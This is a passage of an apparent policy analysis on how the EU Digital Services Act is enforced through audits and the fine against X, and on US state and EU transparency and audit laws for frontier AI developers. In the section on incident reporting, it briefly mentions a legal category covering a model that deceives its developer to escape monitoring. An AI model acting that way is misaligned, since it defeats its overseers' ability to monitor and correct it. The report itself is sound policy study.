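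These totals are a weak measure of how well a platform behaves, because one failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, says they most often failed the rule that they must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the audit reports had a negative verdict on this rule.

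Auditors were much more lenient on the duties concerning risks to society. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that most first-round verdicts on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and that only X received any negative ones. The auditors mainly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a countermeasure. A platform could therefore pass by thoroughly describing a measure that doesn't work.

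The audits don't seem to have improved the risk assessments much either. EPD, a network of groups that promote democracy, compared the 2024 and 2025 assessments and found no meaningful progress in how platforms described threats to elections and public debate. Most platforms still blamed the risks on outsiders rather than on the design of their own services.

### How auditors tested the algorithms

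*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four reports from the first round. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows how the auditors approached three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
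| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported checking how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating it |
| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Cited contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

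Even the same firm used different tests for the same duty. Vague reporting also helped platforms pass. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while EY passed YouTube based on a check that it barely described. An auditor that wants to keep its client therefore has a reason not to mention the limits of its tests.

Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to the auditors' methods, which come from financial auditing. Checking an accounting control once may be enough, because it will probably keep working unless somebody changes it, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so its behaviour can change without anyone altering the settings. Auditors also can't rely on the platform's own explanations. In an earlier study that the paper cites, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts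 that had never commented on anything.

The paper recommends testing the algorithms with simulated users. For example, an auditor could create two groups of accounts registered to 15-year-olds. One group watches football videos and the other watches make-up tutorials, and then all the accounts open the same page. If the ads differ more between the groups than within them, the platform is probably using the teenagers' behaviour to choose ads. The auditor could repeat the test every week at little cost. Small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result, so auditors would have to agree on them before comparing platforms. The method also needs a system that outsiders can use freely, so it would suit a public chatbot better than hiring software.

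The study covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing, but other reviewers reached similar conclusions. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of the first reports and also found that auditors did limited testing and were reluctant to judge recommender systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised the first round of reports for including too little information about data, metrics and methods.

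### The case against X

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of an investigation under the Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2023 | X's duties as a very large platform begin |
| 12 October 2023 | The Commission sends its first formal request for information |
| 18 December 2023 | It opens proceedings |
| 12 July 2024 | After four more requests, it issues preliminary findings against X |
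| 23 September 2024 | X submits its first audit |
| 26 September 2024 | X replies to the preliminary findings |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million |
| 16 July 2026 | It accepts X's plan for fixing two of the three violations |

The fine has three parts:

- **€45 million for the blue checkmark.** Twitter had used the mark for accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but X sold it to anyone who subscribed. Staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.
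- **€35 million for the advertising repository.** Platforms must publish a searchable database of the ads they show. Users of X's version could search only one advertiser in one country at a time, and X made them wait 200 seconds for every report, even an empty one.
- **€40 million for obstructing researchers** who wanted access to public data.

The decision blacks out the turnover of X's parent company, X Holdings, but states that the three fines together are below 6% of it, so the turnover must have been more than €2 billion. The Commission treated the novelty of the law as a reason for leniency. The fines come to about €145,000 a day over the 830 days from the start of X's duties to the decision.

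If X ignores the decision, the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion. The Commission also has milder options, as in an enforcement pyramid. It raised similar concerns about TikTok's ad repository in May 2025, and TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments to fix the repository (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

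X has asked the General Court to annul the decision. It has also submitted an action plan that promises better search features, faster reports and free data for eligible researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months from July 2026 to make the changes, and an outside auditor must then check them. The Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

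### What exposed the violations

The audit of X arrived ten weeks after the Commission's preliminary findings, so it can't have prompted the case. It also wrongly gave X a positive verdict on the ad repository, which X cited in its defence. The Commission replied that it need not accept an audit "at face-value".

The same audit report contained evidence against X. When the auditors tried to retrieve data from the repository through its API, an interface for other software, they received an error message. The Act requires a working API, so this result alone pointed to a violation. The auditors also wrote that the search results were too difficult for an average user to handle. The Commission cited both observations in its decision. It is therefore important that auditors publish their test results, since a regulator may learn more from them than from the verdict.

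Most of the evidence came from the Commission's own tests. Its staff found that X's website checked for a report exactly 100 times, at two-second intervals, before delivering it. When they bypassed the delay, reports arrived in 15 seconds with no errors, which undermined X's argument that its technology couldn't work faster.

The Commission also used a French study that resembles the back-checks in Gujarat. A researcher collected 31,362 ads that X had shown to 151 users in France, drew a random sample of 250 and found only 58% of them in the repository. This shows that X had left out many ads, even if the 151 users weren't typical, and an auditor could have done the same test.

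Fabbri points out that outsiders could see all three violations without confidential documents. The case is therefore weak evidence that the Commission can detect hidden violations, such as a recommender system that spreads illegal content. According to PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*, the Commission opened a wider investigation of X over illegal content and manipulation on the same day as the successful case, and had not finished it when it issued the fine.

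### Access to data for outside researchers

The Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. They can ask the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts, in a form that software can analyse, or they can ask a national regulator to approve access to internal data.

Access to public data depends on the platform's cooperation, because the platform processes the applications. At first, X offered researchers only an unpublicised email address and a commercial service that cost up to $5,000 a month. Fabbri reports that X approved no applications until 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by May 2024. X rejected some researchers solely because they worked outside the EU. Those it accepted could download a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed. X's terms also banned scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages).

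The X decision rejects several of these practices. Platforms can't use prices to restrict research, refuse applicants because of their location or ban eligible researchers from scraping, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. But researchers who applied to X in 2023 waited more than two years for this ruling, and many projects, such as a study of a particular election, lose much of their value in that time.

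The regulator decides which researchers qualify for internal data, so a platform can't simply turn applicants away. It can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, and they took effect that October, too late to help in the X case. Internal data could reveal much more than public posts, such as how a recommender system ranked videos for users of different ages.

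Researchers cost the Commission little and can find problems that its staff would miss. But they choose topics that interest them and their funders, so some platforms and duties may get no attention.

### Delay, secrecy and political pressure

After opening proceedings, the Commission took almost two years to reach a decision on violations that it called self-explanatory. X caused only a small part of the delay. The Commission gave X about seven more weeks to reply to the preliminary findings, but then took another 14 months to decide. In February 2025 X asked for prompt feedback, and the Commission answered that it was still investigating. If X uses all the time it now has, it will finish its changes in January 2027, nearly three and a half years after its duties began.

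Few investigations had concluded by the time of the X decision. KPMG counted 58 requests for information, 15 investigations and three concluded cases, of which two ended in commitments and one in a fine. Many of the other cases were still open, so the final share of fines may be higher. But platforms have less reason to comply if they expect penalties to take years.

The Commission doesn't normally publish the evidence from its investigations. The US House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican leaders oppose the Act, released the X decision in January 2026, and the Commission published it only months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. X also objects to secrecy. Its advisers could read the full file only in a supervised room for five days. In *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules*, Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) expect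 the EU courts to examine these restrictions.

The US government has attacked the Act as censorship. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's case in the General Court, arguing that the Commission was regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU had a sovereign right to protect its citizens and that the case would not affect trade talks.

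It is hard to tell whether American pressure has weakened enforcement. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called X's fine lower than expected, but that could also be because the law is new. The risk arises because the Commission negotiates tariffs with the United States while deciding whether to fine American companies. Like the PCAOB's levy, the supervisory fee doesn't protect against such political pressure.

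### Auditors who depend on their clients

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. X's first auditor, the consulting firm FTI, gave it the only negative verdicts on risks to society in the 2024 round. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to the DSA Observatory. X may have switched for other reasons, such as price, but other auditors can see that the firm that gave those verdicts lost its client after one year.

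X's 2025 audit gave no conclusions on any duty that the Commission was investigating, including those over which the Commission fined X three months later. In the first round, auditors also declined to give an opinion on risk duties at four platforms under investigation. Holznagel considers such gaps illegitimate. Auditors may want to avoid contradicting the Commission or supplying evidence against a client. But investigations last for years, so the duties that most need checking can go without an audit verdict for several rounds.

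No body routinely inspects these auditors the way the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. It would be easier for the EU than for New York to copy Gujarat's system of centrally assigning and paying auditors, because the EU knows which platforms need an audit and already collects a fee from them. The Commission could raise the fee, pay the auditors from it and assign them to platforms itself. EU lawmakers would first have to amend the Act, which makes each platform responsible for commissioning its own audit.

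## Transparency and audit laws for AI developers

Only a few large companies train the most advanced AI models, so regulators can find them as easily as the EU finds the largest online platforms. California, New York and Illinois make these companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes its own duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Checking whether a company follows its safety plan is much harder. Of the three states, only Illinois will require an outside audit, starting in 2028.

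### What the four laws require

The state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains one and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework, a document that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and how it reduces those risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The company must also publish a report on each new model before or when it releases the model.

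The AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, with lighter duties for providers of many open-source models. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a label that applies automatically to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The state columns in the table come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute.

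| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit | Document the model and summarise its training data; assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general review incident reports; outside auditors check the framework | Commission can demand documents and test models |
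| Who can penalise or sue | Attorney general; staff can sue over retaliation | Attorney general; no private suits under the Act | Attorney general; no private suits under the Act | Commission; no express private right to sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
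| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No provision of its own | Protects safety staff | EU whistleblower directive applies |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

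The states' main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but those clauses set no penalty if it doesn't.

### Finding the companies and checking their claims

New York City's DCWP would have to investigate thousands of employers to learn which ones its hiring law covers. New York State and Illinois solve this problem for AI developers by requiring large ones to register. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement naming its owners and contacts. Illinois can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement and will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration.

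Outsiders can't measure how much computing power a company used, but the companies with the revenue and hardware to cross the threshold are well known. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders couldn't verify this under New York City's definition of hiring software.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in 2026, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test should keep the number of companies with the full duties much smaller.

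Anyone with a list of companies can check which ones haven't published a framework, so the detection probability p in the deterrence model is close to 100% for that violation. It is far lower for a false or broken promise. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before its own staff use it widely. The public can read the promise and, for released models, a summary of the results. But it can't see whether the company ran the tests before that use began, whether it left out any that went badly, or what happened with models it never released.

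Large developers must send the states summaries, normally every three months, of their risk assessments for the internal use of unreleased models. But the developers write these summaries themselves, and none of the three laws provides for routine inspections to check them. The attorneys general can probably demand documents under their general powers if they suspect a violation. The law firm Akerman concludes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

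Employees are therefore an especially important source of information. California and Illinois protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. In a California retaliation case, once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Employees in other roles must rely on general whistleblower laws. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections, which leaves out many outside testers. None of the state laws pays whistleblowers an award.

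Because there are so few companies to regulate, a state can also examine each of them every year. It then doesn't need to choose between random and targeted checks, and its officials will remember who broke the law last time. But officials may grow too close to the companies, as Ayres and Braithwaite feared.

### What companies have disclosed so far

Published frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 has changed anything. The statute notes that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported enough. The main change is that a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework.

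Incident records are mostly secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The state's attorney general must also start publishing anonymised information about employees' reports that month. New York's first incident summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Even then, a low number of incidents would not show that the models are safe, because the definition of an incident is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as unauthorised access only if the theft results in death or injury. The Assembly's analysis confirms that amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. One category doesn't require any injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test for such behaviour, in a way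 that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the developer judges whether the increase is material, and has an obvious incentive to decide that it isn't.

More public evidence exists about AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted disclosures. OpenAI's was short and general. Google used one brief statement for products ranging from advertising to YouTube, though it admitted that its data might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item the law lists. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect people's data or copyright.

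The law requires little more. Before passing it, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range. The law also sets no common format, so it is hard to compare companies or notice what they have left out.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to go through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect that penalty, and they must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. An author whose books a company used for training would have to show a loss caused by the company's failure to disclose that use, rather than by the use itself, so most authors would do better to sue over copyright.

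Disclosing can cost a company more than such a penalty. If an honest summary added $1 million to a company's expected copyright costs, the company would save money by not disclosing, even if it paid $2,500 a day for a year, or $912,500. The penalty could be much larger if a court counted every affected user as a separate violation, but a company might reasonably bet against that. The three companies posted summaries anyway, perhaps because vague ones add little legal risk.

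xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in federal court. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the Constitution. It also argued that competitors would learn more from the summaries than consumers would. That is a fair objection to detailed disclosure to the public, but a state could avoid the problem by having a regulator or an auditor inspect the data in confidence.

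### Statements about the AI Act on Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) gives some idea of how smaller developers have responded to the EU's AI Act. The researchers searched more than four million repository cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Repository cards are the pages where people describe the models, datasets and applications they share. The researchers collected the cards in September 2026, soon after the Commission gained the power to fine.

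Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act in a relevant way, about one in 3,000. About 81% of these, and 94% of the 1,012 that were for models, contained mainly a statement about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or two. Some owners said they complied, and others said users were responsible for complying. Few explained how they had met the requirements.

The low number doesn't mean the other owners were breaking the law. Many of the items are datasets, applications or small specialised models that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover. Others may qualify for the open-source exemption, although their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A developer can also comply without mentioning the Act. This is the same null compliance found among New York's employers, but on a much larger scale.

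Some owners were confused about the law's scope. One argued that the Act didn't apply because training had used fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no such threshold.

Other users did little to police the platform. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that alleged violations, ten of them started by one person. In three cases, other users reported that person as a spammer.

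The study barely covers the largest developers, which deal with the Commission directly. The Commission has had the power to fine them for only four months. In its case against X under the Digital Services Act, it issued the fine almost 26 months after its first formal request for information. At that pace, an AI Act case that began in August 2026 would end in October 2028.

### Illinois's independent audits

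From January 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has met the framework requirements in SB 315. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work. The firm compares the audits with those under the Digital Services Act.

The comparison isn't entirely favorable, because the AI developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent crude bribery, but a strict auditor may still lose the client, as perhaps happened to X's first auditor. SB 315 doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client, and no public body approves or inspects the auditors.

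The small number of developers makes this problem worse. If an audit firm has five clients that pay equally, losing one costs it a fifth of its income from this work, and it may find few other developers to replace that client. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can more easily risk offending one.

Legislators could remove much of the pressure by having the state assign the auditors, as Gujarat does, and pay them from the fee it already has to charge developers to administer the law. The state would need staff who could judge whether an AI auditor is competent.

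The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for documents that might help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they make the auditor's work harder for others to check. The law doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that the developer ran a test, but can't repeat it.

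Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that an auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Experience employing or contracting with experts counts toward this requirement, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing some in. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist for AI auditing compared with the detailed standards accountants have.

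The audit is also limited to the section of the law that covers frameworks and published statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could miss a hidden incident and still have done the job properly. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promises little and keeps those promises will pass.

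Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask to see the report are legally entitled only to a redacted version. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that could threaten security, but it must describe and justify what it removes.

An adverse finding has no automatic consequence. The auditor describes any material departures from the requirements and recommends improvements, but the developer doesn't have to make them. Unlike platforms under the Digital Services Act, it doesn't have to explain why it rejects a recommendation either. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and the published report could provide much of the evidence.

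A developer can also respond to an audit by weakening its framework. If an auditor finds that a company skipped a promised test, the company can delete the promise and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. This doesn't excuse the earlier violation, but the next audit will be based on the weaker text. But reporters and researchers can compare the two versions, and a company may not want to explain in public why it stopped testing for something dangerous.

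### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits sooner but has not made them compulsory. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

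Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. This matters less if the first audits start later in the year.

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can expect bad publicity and anger from the White House, but no fine under the accord. It might still be fined under state law, because all three states ban large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely told the public that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls could break that rule, even if it had no legal duty to hire an auditor.

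The accord could also give AI auditors a year of practice before Illinois's law requires their work. If the companies published the results, Illinois would learn which methods work and which findings the companies dispute.

### Whether the penalties are high enough

California and New York both reduced their penalties before the laws took effect. The California Assembly's analysis shows that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered its maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for lower amounts. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York weakened the requirements on developers after pressure from the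 technology industry.

The next table shows the maximum penalty for one violation as a share of revenue.

| Developer's yearly revenue | New York or Illinois, first violation | New York or Illinois, later violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | About 3% (€15 million) |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% ($150 million) |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | 3% ($1.5 billion) |

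The states' maximum penalty for a first violation is less than twice what a New York City employer could in theory owe for going a year without a bias audit.

The Illinois penalties are too low to deter a developer that considers only money from skipping an audit. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. A developer that skipped it two years in a row would owe at most $1 million the first time and $3 million the second, which is the same as the cost of two audits. If a critical report would also add $10 million to the developer's expected costs in later lawsuits, the fines would never be high enough to make the audit worthwhile.

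Developers may comply anyway because they need the trust of customers, investors and governments, and because a lawsuit by a state attorney general could expose internal emails that would embarrass them more than a fine would. These pressures work best on well-known companies and visible violations, and do much less to deter a company from quietly skipping a test.

The best argument against heavier fines is that they could make developers' promises vaguer, since developers write the promises they are punished for breaking. If a broken promise could cost $1 billion, a company's lawyers would replace "we will test every model for three months" with "we will carry out appropriate testing". Auditors and the public would then have less to check. New York partly guards against this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk. The AI Act goes further because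 the law itself, not the company's own plan, requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The same argument is much weaker for false statements and missing documents. A higher fine for publishing no framework can't make the framework vaguer. A higher fine for false statements wouldn't threaten honest companies much, since all three state laws exempt statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A state could therefore raise those two penalties to a share of revenue. Before raising the penalty for breaking a framework, it could set minimum tests that every framework must include.

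Heavier enforcement has other drawbacks. Every additional inspector or auditor with access to a developer's secrets could leak them. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure rules can also take staff away from policing more harmful practices. A state with few AI experts may do better to investigate one serious allegation properly than to check the wording of ten frameworks.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

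The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. The National Law Review reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the President signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. CIO Dive notes that the order named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as a problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration.

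An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override the state laws, or a court could find that they conflict with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

These three laws share most of their text, so a developer could publish one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and use the Illinois audit everywhere. Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state, which is a serious concern for AI regulation in general but a weaker one for these laws. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said Congress and the President should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. In a related article, Dougherty adds that lawmakers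 estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI. Their rules may therefore become a national standard in practice.

The states also let developers follow some federal rules in place of state ones. California and New York let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. Illinois extends this to its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least as strict as its own. If the standards due in January 2027 became federal guidance that met this test, a developer could choose to follow them instead of the Illinois rules. A developer that then broke them would violate Illinois law and face a fine, even though the standards began as a voluntary commitment. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without requiring audits itself, developers could drop the outside auditor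 whenever they left the accord.
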